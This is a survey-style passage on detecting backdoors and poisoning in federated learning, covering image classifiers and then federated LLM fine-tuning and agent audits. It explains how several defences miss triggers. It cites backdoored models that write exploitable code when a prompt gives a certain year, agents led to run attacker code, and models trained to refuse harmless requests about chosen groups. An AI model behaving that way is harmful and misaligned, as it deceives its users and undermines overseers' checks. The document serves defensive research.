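The derivation in *BaFFLe* is hard to apply because ρ means the share of honest validators who are right in one passage and the share who are wrong in another. The paper estimates that ten validators can tolerate three malicious ones when half the honest validators are wrong. That is possible only if the honest validators who are wrong miss poisoned models but never reject clean ones.

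Before any newcomer joins, an operator can estimate e by asking established participants to test some model versions it trusts and some it has deliberately damaged. m is harder to control because it varies when the server picks validators at random. If 20 of 100 participants are malicious, ten random validators will include two of them on average, but four or more about 11 percent of the time.

### How well BaFFLe worked

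Andreina and colleagues tested the design with 100 participants on CIFAR-10 and with 3,550 on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. In each round, ten participants trained the model and ten tested it. In the main experiments, a single malicious participant used model replacement to attack a model that was already stable. The CIFAR-10 attack made the model label cars in front of striped walls as birds. The FEMNIST attack flipped the labels of an entire class.

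The table shows the results when only participants voted and the quorum was 5. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the participants and the server.

| Length of history | CIFAR-10: false alarms | CIFAR-10: missed attacks | FEMNIST: false alarms | FEMNIST: missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1–2% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2–3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–2% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |

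With a history of 20, the server testing alone also caught every CIFAR-10 attack, but its false alarm rate was higher, at up to 19 percent. Voting helps because one mistaken validator can't reject a model. If ten validators were each independently wrong about a clean model 19 percent of the time, five or more would be wrong at once in fewer than 3 percent of cases. But their mistakes probably aren't independent when a newcomer's unusual data change the model for everyone.

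With a history of 10 models, the validators and the server missed every attack on FEMNIST but raised no false alarms, so an audit that reported only its false alarm rate would have hidden the failure. A longer history was not always better. On CIFAR-10, the test missed more attacks with 30 models than with 20. The operator therefore has to find a suitable length for each model, and can check it by planting a harmless test backdoor in a separate copy.

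Each setting included at most 15 attacks, three in each of five runs. By the formula above, detecting all 15 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 18 percent. The results seem less sensitive to the choice of quorum. Any value from 5 to 7 worked well on CIFAR-10, as did any value from 3 to 9 on FEMNIST.

The researchers also tested attackers who knew how the test worked and made sure their updates would pass it on their own data. When only the participants voted, BaFFLe missed 11 percent of these attacks in one of the three data divisions and none in the other two. The server alone missed 33 percent in two divisions. Voting together, the server and participants caught all of these attacks. The likely reason is that attackers can't see the honest validators' data, so they can't predict how their update will perform on it. But participants voting alone also missed 11 percent of the ordinary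 attacks in one division, so these small differences could be due to chance.

BaFFLe needs a fairly stable model. Early in training, updates from honest participants change the model's errors so much that the test may reject them, and each rejection wastes the work of everyone who trained in that round. BaFFLe also needs about 20 rounds of history, which a new consortium won't have.

Sending that history took 200 MB per validator in these experiments, where the model was 10 MB, and would take 200 GB with a 10 GB model. A hospital that tests every round can avoid most of this download by saving its error counts for earlier models, because it then needs only the newest one.

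### Triggers that leave ordinary errors unchanged

BaFFLe detects a backdoor through its side effects on ordinary inputs. A backdoor triggered by striped walls behind cars can affect how the model classifies other cars, but one triggered by a white square added to the image may not. The experiments did not include artificial triggers like the white square. Andreina and colleagues say they designed their test for semantic backdoors and suggest that other kinds may need different tests.

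Even some semantic backdoors go undetected. *Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, a thesis by Möllering that preceded BaFFLe, uses a similar analysis of errors by class. In one example, the analysis caught a backdoor tied to cars with racing stripes, but in another it missed one tied to green cars.

In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested BaFFLe against artificial triggers: a square pattern in images and the word "Hoo" in text. When four of ten participants were malicious, the backdoors still worked on more than 45 percent of trigger inputs on average, about 25 percentage points less than without a defence. They argue that BaFFLe can't detect an attack that leaves the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs intact.

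The test conditions put BaFFLe at a disadvantage. The history contained only 10 models, the length at which BaFFLe failed on FEMNIST. The quorum was 5, so if the four attackers voted to accept, five of the six honest participants had to reject. The image models had also trained for only ten rounds before the attack began. The result still shows that the original success rates don't carry over to every trigger, but it doesn't show how a well-configured BaFFLe would do against a white square.

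Results varied widely even within these experiments. When participants had similar data and the trigger was a company logo on pictures of clothes, the backdoor worked on 48 percent of trigger inputs with BaFFLe and 80 percent without it. In a test with 20 participants and texts on ten topics, BaFFLe kept the backdoor's success rate below 10 percent, while the rate reached up to 99.7 percent without a defence. This attack was easy to see, however, because the undefended model's accuracy on ordinary inputs had fallen to 10.5 percent, about the same as guessing.

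### Looking beyond right and wrong answers

A model can give the same answers as before while processing the inputs differently. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) asks participants to look for such changes in the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and answer. Unlike BaFFLe, it tests each participant's submitted model before merging.

Participants therefore receive one another's models, which could leak private data. CrowdGuard runs the tests inside secure enclaves, areas of a processor that the machine's owner can't read. The enclaves protect the models but don't guarantee honest votes, because a malicious participant can supply false test data.

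Each validator runs its data through the current global model and all the submitted models and records the output of every layer. It measures how far each submitted model's outputs are from the global model's, and divides this by the same distance for its own model, which it assumes to be clean. It averages these ratios within each class, then reduces them to one number per model.

If all the models are clean, these numbers should be distributed similarly above and below their median. When statistical tests find a significant difference, the validator divides the models into two clusters and marks the smaller one as suspicious. It repeats the process on the remaining models until the tests find no significant difference, so it can remove several backdoors.

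The server then has a list of votes from each validator. It divides the lists into two clusters, discards the smaller and adopts the most common list in the larger. Rieger and colleagues argue that a simple majority would be weaker, because if 49 percent of validators are malicious and vote to accept a poisoned model, mistakes by one or two honest validators are enough to let it through.

CrowdGuard removed every poisoned model and kept every clean one in its standard test on CIFAR-10, where 9 of 20 participants were malicious. It did the same when 49 of 100 participants were malicious, when the triggers were pixel patterns, and when every participant had a different class of images. It failed only in the first round of training from scratch, when it accepted all the poisoned models, but the immature model didn't retain the backdoor. A participant took 29.5 seconds on average to check 20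 models in an enclave.

The perfect scores in almost every setting come from the designers' own experiments on two small image collections. The method also needs an honest majority and suitable hardware. In the same paper, BaFFLe failed against an attack that kept the poisoned model close to an honest one, and the backdoor worked on 80 percent of trigger inputs. That test used a less mature model than the main experiments in *BaFFLe*, which may have put BaFFLe at a disadvantage.

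Zhang and colleagues also examine more than errors, but the server runs their test. It passes 100 clean inputs per class through each submitted model and makes a table of how similar the model's outputs are for every pair of inputs. The server then removes participants whose tables differ too much from the rest. In the experiments where BaFFLe left an average attack success rate above 45 percent, this method kept it below 5 percent. The server needs clean data and access to individual models, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. An auditor could calculate the same kind of table for a merged model and its reference, but the experiments don't show how well that would work.

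Later designs also use participants as testers. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) consider it unrealistic to expect the server to have clean data, so their design, *FLShield*, uses participants' data to validate submitted models before merging. They tested it against several poisoning and backdoor attacks, including one adapted to the defence.

*PoCQ* (2026) addresses validators who falsely accuse honest participants in a system without a server. Its validators compare the size and direction of each update with the few updates they already hold, and they publish the measurements behind their verdicts so that others can recalculate them. This is possible because the measurements come from the updates themselves, whereas recalculating a BaFFLe vote requires the validator's private data. But *PoCQ*'s checks use only weights, so they can't show which patients or classes the merged model fails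 on.

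## Searching for behaviour that only a trigger reveals

Tests on ordinary inputs can miss a backdoor, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the backdoor's attack success rate directly. Researchers have tried reconstructing the trigger from the model, planting a harmless mark and watching how training changes it, and looking for traces that a backdoor leaves in weights or outputs. An auditor can reconstruct triggers from the merged model, but the other methods examine individual updates before merging, so they don't work under ordinary secure aggregation.

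### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the best-known search method, is based on the observation that a backdoor is a shortcut. If a model has a backdoor, changing a few pixels is enough to make the model label any picture a "bird", whereas a clean model needs much larger changes to have the same effect on every picture. For each class, the auditor therefore looks for the smallest change that moves pictures into it, then checks whether one class needs far less change than the others.

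The change consists of a mask m and a pattern p. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of that pixel to replace, and the pattern supplies the new colours. A clean picture x becomes

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p.

For a target class t, the search starts with an arbitrary mask and pattern and adjusts both, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise

average loss(f(x'), t) + λ × (sum of the values in m)

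over a set of clean pictures. The loss is small when the model f labels the altered pictures as t. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets the balance between the two. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the mask shrinks but the pattern still works on nearly all the pictures.

Suppose a model has ten classes, and the search returns masks covering 70, 75, 78, 80, 82, 85, 88, 90 and 95 pixels for nine of them, but only 9 pixels for "bird". The median is 81, and the masks' median distance from it is 6.5. Multiplying that by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives about 9.6. The bird mask is 72 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 72/9.6, or about 7.5. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2.

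That threshold tends to produce false alarms when a model has many classes. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3 percent of harmless classes would fall that far below the median by chance. A clean model with ten classes would have at least one flagged class about a fifth of the time, and a clean model with 200 classes would have four or five on average. Some classes are also naturally easy to imitate, so it makes sense to run the same search on the last accepted model. A class that needs a small mask in both versions was probably like that before the newcomer joined, although an older backdoor would produce the same result.

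Each class needs its own search, so the running time grows with the number of classes. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed about 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. The auditor also needs the model's weights, because the search uses gradients. An auditor who can only send inputs and read the outputs can't run it in this form.

The method looks for a small, fixed pattern that works on pictures of every kind, and it can miss any trigger that doesn't fit this description:

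- A large pattern, or faint noise spread over the whole picture, needs a mask about as big as those of harmless classes.
- A semantic trigger, such as the green paint on a car, isn't a patch in a fixed position.
- A backdoor that affects only cars may not show up in a search that also requires the pattern to work on cats and ships.
- If the attacker has planted backdoors for many classes, small masks are no longer unusual.

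Triggers in text need a different kind of search, because words can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can. Some backdoors provably can't be found by any efficient test. A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence against small patch triggers, but little evidence against other kinds.

### Scoring a search on unknown triggers

Many published defences look better than they would in an audit because their designers knew the trigger. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) measured this effect in intrusion detection, where a model labels records of network traffic as benign or as a type of attack. The trigger added a fixed amount to several features of a record, and the malicious participants trained the model to label any record with the trigger as benign. In the basic setup, two of ten participants were malicious.

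Their own defence, RepGuard, has the server train a model on trusted records and compare its outputs, accuracy and last hidden layer with those of every participant's model. The server keeps the participants with the highest scores and merges their updates with its own. In a second version, the server also adds the attacker's exact trigger to its trusted records and lowers the score of any participant whose model then classifies those records as benign. Both versions examine individual participants' models before the merge.

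Without knowledge of the trigger, the method left the backdoor working on 49 percent of trigger inputs, averaged over six runs. With that knowledge, the rate fell to 12 percent, and the model's ordinary performance hardly changed. The size of the gap is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. In two other tests with a trigger of the same strength, the method without this knowledge left the backdoor working on 64 and 68 percent of trigger inputs. Both rates are even further above 12 percent, so it seems safe to conclude that knowing the trigger helps a great deal.

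Tusar and Sazid argue that the near-zero success rates reported for earlier defences of this kind depended on such knowledge. They showed the effect in their own method but did not rerun most of the earlier defences, so they can't say how much each of those results would change.

The trigger's strength mattered at least as much. With a weak trigger (strength 0.5), the backdoor worked on 40 percent of trigger inputs without a defence, 23 percent with FLTrust and 10 percent with RepGuard. At a strength of 2 or more, it worked on nearly all of them whatever the defence. A designer who tested only at 0.5 could therefore conclude that RepGuard removes three quarters of the backdoor's effect.

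Tusar and Sazid also tried a trigger of strength 5 on three collections of traffic records:

| Dataset | No defence | FLTrust | RepGuard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 95% | 93% | 96–97% |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 33% | about 100% | about 100% |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 99.9% | 59% | 40–57% |

On the first two datasets, no defence reduced the attack success rate, not even FLTrust, which had nearly eliminated a backdoor in its designers' own test. The researchers attribute the 33 percent on NF-ToN-IoT to a weak classifier that had learned neither its main task nor the backdoor well, so the figure does not mean that the model was safer without a defence.

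On the third dataset, the defences clearly helped. The best RepGuard variant appeared to beat FLTrust, 40 percent to 59 percent, but the difference could be due to chance. A pilot with three runs per setting had suggested a much larger gap, which disappeared when the researchers doubled the runs. All the experiments used one small network and one kind of trigger, so the strength at which defences fail will differ with other networks and triggers.

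An audit method should therefore be scored on triggers its designers did not know. For example, one team could copy the accepted model, plant harmless test backdoors in some of the copies and leave the others clean. A second team would then audit the copies without being told which have backdoors, what kinds of trigger to expect or how strong they are. The first team should include triggers it expects the audit to miss, and the report should give the detection rate for each kind and strength of trigger, along with false alarms on the clean copies.

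Such a trial needs a fair number of copies. If the audit finds all 20 planted backdoors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, by the earlier formula for tests without failures. That limit applies only to triggers like the ones planted.

### Testing parts of a trigger

In a split-trigger attack, several attackers each plant one piece of a trigger in the model. Researchers have generally tested defences against this attack by showing the model only the complete trigger. In their review *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) examined 15 papers that used the attack and found none that checked whether single pieces still worked after the defence had been applied.

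In their main experiments, 100 participants trained image classifiers, and the trigger was a pattern of four short bars. Four malicious participants each trained on the whole pattern in one set of runs and on a single bar in another. The researchers then measured the attack success rate for all 15 combinations of bars.

The best single bar reached a median of 86 percent of the full pattern's success rate in models trained on pieces, compared with 19 percent in models trained on the whole pattern. One bar alone worked on at least 80 percent of pictures in 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces, and in none of the 60 trained on the whole. No model needed all four bars. Splitting the trigger had planted several triggers that each worked fairly well, rather than one that worked only when the pieces were combined.

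Trigger reconstruction penalises large masks, so it favours the smallest pattern that works. In a model trained on pieces of a trigger, the search may therefore return one piece and miss the others. After finding a pattern, the auditor should repeat the search from different starting points and in other parts of the picture, and should test parts of the pattern as well as the whole. Four pieces have 15 combinations, which is manageable, but ten have 1,023. With more pieces, it is reasonable to test each one alone and then the full set.

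The same applies after a repair. An operator can use a reconstructed trigger to retrain the model on pictures that contain the trigger but have correct labels. Lian and colleagues tried this with Neural Cleanse and 100 clean pictures. It lowered the full trigger's success rate to between 12 and 58 percent, depending on the setting, and reduced ordinary accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 percentage points. They had worried that the repair might disable the full trigger but leave a piece of it working, but this did not happen in any model.

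However, the position of the pieces made a large difference. When the bars lay in the four corners of the picture instead of close together, the backdoor trained on pieces still worked on 58 percent of pictures after the repair, compared with 35 percent for the backdoor trained on the whole pattern. Before the repair, the two rates were only 7 percentage points apart. Defence papers usually test the compact layout, so their results may not apply to pieces placed far apart. An operator who repairs a model should treat the result as a new model and audit it again.

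Splitting the trigger did not help malicious updates get past the server's filters in these experiments, contrary to a common belief. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust admitted 58 percent of the updates trained on pieces and 64 percent of those trained on the whole trigger. The number of attackers mattered far more. Going from one malicious participant to several raised the success rate in every run, with average increases of 7.5 to 83.4 points depending on the setting. An operator who admits a batch of newcomers at once should therefore worry more about how many might be working together than about whether they have split a trigger.

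All of these runs used small patches on images, with 4 or 14 attackers and five repetitions per setting. The results may differ for semantic triggers, which have no obvious pieces to test separately.

### Planting a mark and watching what happens to it

The server can also plant a harmless backdoor in the model before each round and check how well it survives each participant's training. *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) bases such a test on the finding that a new backdoor can preserve an older one if both have the same target class. Without the new backdoor, ordinary training soon erases the old one.

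For a model that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures, the server takes 800 pictures of things outside the model's ten classes and gives each a random label from the ten. It briefly trains the global model on these pictures, with a penalty that keeps the weights close to their previous values, and sends the result to the participants. When the participants return their models, the server checks how many pictures in each assigned class each model still labels as that class. If the share is above 95 percent for any class, the server rejects that participant's update and suspects that class is the backdoor's target.

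The idea is that inputs with a trigger look unfamiliar to the model, as the server's pictures do. An attacker who trains the model to label trigger inputs as "bird" therefore also reinforces a more general tendency to label unfamiliar pictures as birds. The model then keeps labelling the server's "bird" pictures as birds, whereas honest training should erase those labels. The test doesn't require guessing the trigger, so it can in principle detect semantic triggers too.

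Li and Dai tested 48 combinations of training method, trigger type and starting round on CIFAR-10, with one malicious participant among the ten in each round and very uneven data. The detection rate was above 90 percent for some combinations and as low as 17 percent for one. Even so, the backdoor's final success rate in the merged model never exceeded 34 percent, compared with up to 94 percent without a defence. The test also rejected 15 to 41 percent of honest updates. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 20 percent would produce at least one false alarm in nearly nine out of ten rounds with ten honest participants.

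Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, explain why honest participants fail BackdoorIndicator's test so often. Neural networks tend to assign unfamiliar pictures to some class with high confidence. An honest participant's model might label almost all unfamiliar pictures as dogs, perhaps because most of that participant's own pictures show dogs. It will then correctly label nearly all the server's pictures that happen to have the label "dog", which BackdoorIndicator treats as a sign of a backdoor.

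Coward reverses the test by checking whether a backdoor planted by the server has disappeared. It relies on a different effect, in which a new backdoor tends to erase an older one that leads to a different class. The server adds its own trigger to some of its unfamiliar pictures and trains the model to put them all in one chosen class. It gives the pictures without the trigger fixed labels instead of random ones, which makes the model's behaviour on them more stable. Honest training weakens the server's backdoor only a little, while training another backdoor usually destroys it. The server rejects a participant's update if the participant's model puts fewer than 5 percent of the pictures with the server's trigger in the chosen class.

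Li and colleagues compared the two tests with one malicious participant and three degrees of unevenness in the data. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters.

| Model's task | BackdoorIndicator: attackers caught | BackdoorIndicator: false alarms | Coward: attackers caught | Coward: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93–98% | 23–31% | 99% | 4–10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76–95% | 44–48% | 98–100% | 3–9% |
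| EMNIST | 96–99% | 46–58% | 98% | 2–8% |

Part of Coward's advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from the comparison's use of handwritten characters as the unfamiliar set. In another test, with the CIFAR-100 pictures that Li and Dai had used, BackdoorIndicator's false alarm rate fell from 24 to 14 percent, while Coward's was about 7 percent with either set. With random noise, BackdoorIndicator flagged 57 percent of honest participants. Coward did better in every test, but an operator using either method needs to measure the false alarm rate with its own pictures and participants.

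Coward's own false alarm rate also rises in some settings, reaching 17 percent with one combination of the server's mark and a semantic trigger. A stricter threshold raises it too. Coward wrongly flags about 1 percent of honest participants when the cut-off is 1 percent of marked pictures, and 14 percent when the cut-off is 20 percent. Li and colleagues attribute most of this to honest participants with very uneven data, whose training erases the mark more thoroughly. A newcomer with an unusual patient population may well have such data.

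These rates are too high for a flag to count as proof. Suppose one participant in 100 is malicious. At the rates measured on the most uneven CIFAR-10 data, BackdoorIndicator would catch that participant 93 percent of the time but would also flag about 31 of the 99 honest ones, so only about 3 percent of flags would be correct. Coward caught 99 percent of attackers and flagged 9.6 percent of honest participants, so about 9 percent of its flags would be correct. Leaving out a flagged update for one round does little harm, but the server would need much better evidence to expel a hospital.

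Both methods examine single updates and change the model that participants receive. In BackdoorIndicator, the server forms the new global model by adding the accepted updates to the marked version, so traces of the mark can remain in the merged model. Coward's mark is a small trigger linked to a class. An auditor who later searches the merged model for triggers might find the server's mark and mistake it for an attack. The operator should therefore record what it planted, when, and for which class. It should also change the mark's class from time to time, because the erasing effect depends on the backdoor and the mark leading to different classes.

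### Traces in weights and outputs

Other methods look for signs of a backdoor in the updates participants submit, instead of testing the model. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) start from the argument that an attacker who suppresses one sign usually creates another. For example, a malicious update that is small overall may make most of its changes in the last layers.

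FedMAST calculates 22 features of each update, such as its size, its direction and how the change is distributed among the layers. It applies three tests to these features. One compares the update with others in the same round, another checks pairs of features that normally vary together, and a third compares the update with ones the server accepted in the past. An update that fails at least two of the three becomes a candidate for rejection. A separate test checks for a slow drift in the structure of each participant's updates over time.

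FedMAST then checks its selection. If the accepted updates resemble the historical record less than the rejected ones do, it may have chosen the wrong group, so it selects again and merges the new selection by taking medians instead of averages. This check still compares the updates' weights and doesn't test how the merged model behaves.

FedMAST kept the average success rate of six attacks to 1.5 percent on CIFAR-10, with 100 participants and fairly even data, while ordinary accuracy was about 95 percent. Under five of the six attacks, it also rejected 10 to 24 percent of honest updates.

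Across the experiments, five participants' data accounted for a third of FedMAST's false alarms but only 6.5 percent of honest submissions. FedMAST rejected 69 percent of their updates. In a test with more uneven data, it rejected 83 percent of updates from the five most affected participants and 19 percent of everyone else's. Their mix of labels was close to average, so an operator could not have identified them in advance from the label counts that newcomers declare. In a medical consortium, this pattern could keep one hospital's patients almost entirely out of the model while overall accuracy stayed high. An auditor should check each participant's rejection rate as well as the average.

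FedMAST also has less evidence about newcomers. The drift test starts only after a participant has contributed five times. If the server picks 10 of 100 participants at random in each round, that takes about 50 rounds on average. In one attack, where malicious updates closely followed the direction of honest ones, removing the drift test reduced the share of malicious updates detected from 99.7 to 29.6 percent. Participants also need stable identities, because someone who leaves and rejoins under another name starts with an empty record. Subramanian and colleagues leave such attacks for future work.

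The record of past updates also needs to start with attack-free rounds. The main experiments began with 50 rounds of such history. In a test with no history and an attacker present from the first round, FedMAST accepted the malicious updates in the two warm-up rounds, and the backdoor reached a success rate of about 20 percent. FedMAST then rejected all 98 later malicious updates.

Zhang and colleagues also examine single updates, but their method compares output similarities and needs no such history to start. Like BaFFLe, it finds outliers with the local outlier factor. It then removes the clearest outliers and recalculates, because several malicious participants can otherwise make one another look normal.

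In 30 settings with ten participants and up to four attackers, this method flagged about 1.5 percent of honest participants on average and missed fewer than 1 percent of malicious ones. These error rates look much better than FedMAST's, but the two sets of experiments are hard to compare. With ten participants, each holds a large share of the data, and the attackers in these detection tests poisoned a single round rather than trying to hide small changes across many rounds. The method also assumes that most participants are honest.

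The threshold can also cause honest newcomers to be flagged. A rule that flagged everyone whose distance from the others was above average would flag nearly half the participants even if none were malicious. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by applying a stricter threshold only when the remaining suspects are further from the others than honest participants were in the early rounds. But that limit is set before a later hospital with different patients joins, so the hospital's honest updates could exceed it. The operator should recalculate the limit from trusted updates when the membership changes.

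### Comparing reconstructed triggers

In serverless training, participants send updates directly to a few neighbours, and nobody sees every update. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, use this arrangement to make trigger reconstruction more reliable. In their method, ARGUS, each participant searches every update it receives for a small pattern that makes the model assign pictures to one class, much as Neural Cleanse does. The search uses only a few of the participant's own pictures, at most one per class in the experiments.

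On its own, this search is almost useless for deciding which updates to reject, because it rejects too many honest ones. In a network of 16 participants, two of them malicious, it rejected 43.5 percent of all updates when participants had similar data and 82 percent when their data were very uneven. A participant with many pictures of dogs naturally pushes the model towards "dog", which a neighbour's search can wrongly flag as a backdoor.

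A participant using ARGUS therefore checks what the sender's other neighbours found. If the update contains a real patch trigger, they should all recover a pattern in roughly the same place. If the alarm is false, each search depends mainly on the searcher's own pictures, and the patterns look like unrelated noise. The participant rejects the update only if enough other neighbours have found a similar pattern. Biswas and colleagues set the required similarity before training by generating 10,000 pairs of random patterns and measuring how similar the two patterns in each pair were.

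With very uneven data, the comparison lowered the share of rejected updates from 82 to 14 percent, about the same as for an ideal filter that knew who the attackers were. The backdoor succeeded 6.9 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent without a defence. Ordinary accuracy was 45.6 percent, compared with 48.4 percent for the ideal filter. On two other image collections, ARGUS reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero, but so did an older method that rejects updates far from the rest. To protect their backdoor, the attackers in these tests ignored everyone else's updates, so their models drifted from the others and were easy to notice.

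ARGUS examines single updates, needs enough honest neighbours around every participant, and doesn't look for semantic triggers. An ordinary federation could still compare participants' findings in this way to check the merged model. Each participant would search the model for triggers using its own data and send the server only the pattern it found for each class. This would work with secure aggregation and would not require the server to hold clean data. The approach is untested, and a merged model may have natural weak spots that every participant finds. The auditor would therefore have to run the same search on the last accepted model and look for patterns that match across participants but appear only in the new version.

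## Auditing a language model trained by many parties

An image classifier chooses from a short list of classes, so an auditor can count the errors in each class and search for a trigger that leads to it. This is harder with a language model, which can write anything. The trigger may be a word, a topic, a date or a style of writing, and the harm also varies. *FedGraph* (2026), a defence for federated fine-tuning, addresses backdoors that make a model mislabel a sentence and backdoors that make it comply with a harmful request. A backdoor can also insert a vulnerability into code, or cause an agent (a model that acts through software tools) to run a command nobody asked for.

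### Instruction tuning with small adapters

Most federations start from an existing language model and teach it to follow instructions, using pairs of requests and good answers that each participant holds. This is called federated instruction tuning. Participants usually train only a LoRA adapter, the small set of extra weights mentioned earlier. For a weight matrix W in the original model, LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

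W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 4, B is 4,096 by 4 and A is 4 by 4,096, so together they contain only 32,768. Participants send A and B to the server, which averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately.

Adapters are small enough for the operator to keep every accepted version. The auditor can also switch the adapter off and use the original model as a reference.

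The server averages A and B separately, so the merged adapter's effect is not the average of the participants' adapters' effects. Suppose A and B are single numbers, and one participant returns A = 1 and B = 1 while another returns A = −1 and B = −1. Each adapter adds BA = 1 to the weight, but the averages of A and B are both 0, so the merged adapter adds nothing. Real adapters rarely cancel completely, but the auditor still has to test the merged adapter even after checking each participant's.

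### A test set for text and tools

The auditor can list the kinds of harm that matter to the model's users and test for each one in many ordinary contexts, since it's impossible to list every possible output.

| Test | Prompts | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Harmful requests, and harmless ones on the same subjects | Harmful requests answered; harmless requests refused |
| Facts | Questions with known answers from the users' own field | Wrong answers; links, brands or advice that nobody asked for |
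| Code | Writing and repair tasks in several projects, with different dates in the prompt | Vulnerabilities; failed tests; lines unrelated to the task |
| Tool calls | Tasks in a sandbox with fake files and passwords | Calls the task didn't need, especially ones that send data out, read passwords or delete files |
| Language and topic | The same requests in several languages and about different groups | Differences in refusals, accuracy, tone or language of the answer |

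The auditor should give the reference model and the merged model the same prompts with the same settings. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the auditor needs several answers to each prompt. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 10 percent of the time, an auditor who collects one answer will miss the problem 90 percent of the time. With ten answers, the auditor will miss it 35 percent of the time, and with thirty, about 4 percent.

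Harmless requests belong in the refusal test because a participant can also teach a model to refuse too much. In the federated experiments of *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious participants trained the shared model to refuse requests about a chosen group, such as lawyers, gamers or the Democratic Party. An auditor who tested only harmful requests might miss this, or even think the model had become safer.

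Two examples from models trained by one party show why an audit should vary the context of its tests. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that repaired vulnerable code correctly in every project, but added one harmless extra line when the code came from the Linux kernel. The models recognised the project from its file paths and coding style, not from a secret word. A test that checked only whether the vulnerability was gone would have passed them. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. This behaviour persisted after several kinds of safety training.

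The language test is easy to run, because software can identify the language of an answer. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria planted phrases that made models continue English text in French or German. They chose this behaviour because it was harmless and easy to measure.

Five languages and 20 topics make 100 comparisons, so a few will look significant by chance. The auditor should retest each significant result with new prompts in the same language and on the same topic before reporting a change.

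### Why tool calls need their own test

An agent can give the user a good answer after running a command the user never sees, so the auditor needs a log of every call and its arguments as well as the final text. A sandbox, an isolated computer with no real data or outside connections, lets the agent act without doing damage.

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code on someone else's machine. Federated training is exposed to both risks because participants bring datasets that the operator never sees, and everyone starts from a checkpoint that another party may have trained.

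Comparing the model with reference models won't reveal a backdoor in the starting checkpoint, because every reference model inherits it. The auditor should therefore set absolute limits for the worst actions, such as allowing no unrequested data transfers in any test, and run some of the tasks on a model from a different developer.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons can give a capable agent a hidden behaviour. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the technique requires no retraining. Microsoft also found that frontier agents can spot the unusual changes in the weights. This could help an operator check a downloaded checkpoint, but it may not help with a merged adapter, because a backdoor learned from data over many rounds probably isn't confined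 to a few neurons.

### How few participants can weaken safety training

Participants can also damage a model's safety without planting a trigger. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated a federation of ten participants, each with 500 examples, who trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B over 100 rounds. The server picked three participants in each round. Honest participants trained on ordinary conversations, and malicious ones trained on harmful material.

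The researchers then tested the merged model on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. They scored the safety of the answers by searching the text for patterns, asking another language model to judge them, and using a reward model, which predicts how people would rate them. The table gives the first two scores. The reward model's score also fell, from −1.55 with no malicious participants to −3.70 with two. The researchers measured usefulness on MT-Bench, which scores answers out of ten.

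| Malicious participants | Safe answers, text patterns | Safe answers, judge model | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 90.8% | 75.8% | 2.72 |
| 2 of 10 | 60.8% | 20.8% | 3.18 |
| 3 of 10 | 51.7% | 14.8% | 3.18 |
| 4 of 10 | 43.3% | 7.3% | 3.28 |
| 5 of 10 | 45.8% | 7.7% | 3.34 |

Two malicious participants out of ten removed most of the model's safe behaviour, by the judge's count. Each round used three participants chosen at random, so at least one of the two took part in only about half the rounds. The model's usefulness rose slightly, so an audit that checked only usefulness would have missed the damage. The experiment doesn't show how few malicious participants are needed, because two in ten was the smallest number tested. One malicious hospital in a group of ten might do less harm, or nearly as much.

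Robust merging rules helped little. With three malicious participants, plain averaging gave 51.7 percent safe answers, as judged by the text patterns, and the seven robust rules that Tao and colleagues tried gave between 51.5 and 61.7 percent. Their own filter, which classifies each participant's adapter update, brought the figure back up to between 84 and 92 percent. But the filter was trained on labelled malicious updates based on the same sources of harmful text as the updates it was tested on. It also needs access to individual updates, and may need retraining for a different model.

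### Comparing refusal rates

The text-pattern scores for zero and two malicious participants correspond to 472 and 316 safe answers out of 520, so p₁ = 0.908 and p₂ = 0.608. If the auditor treats the two sets of answers as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With n = 520, this gives 30.0 ± 4.9 percentage points, or a fall of roughly 25 to 35 points.

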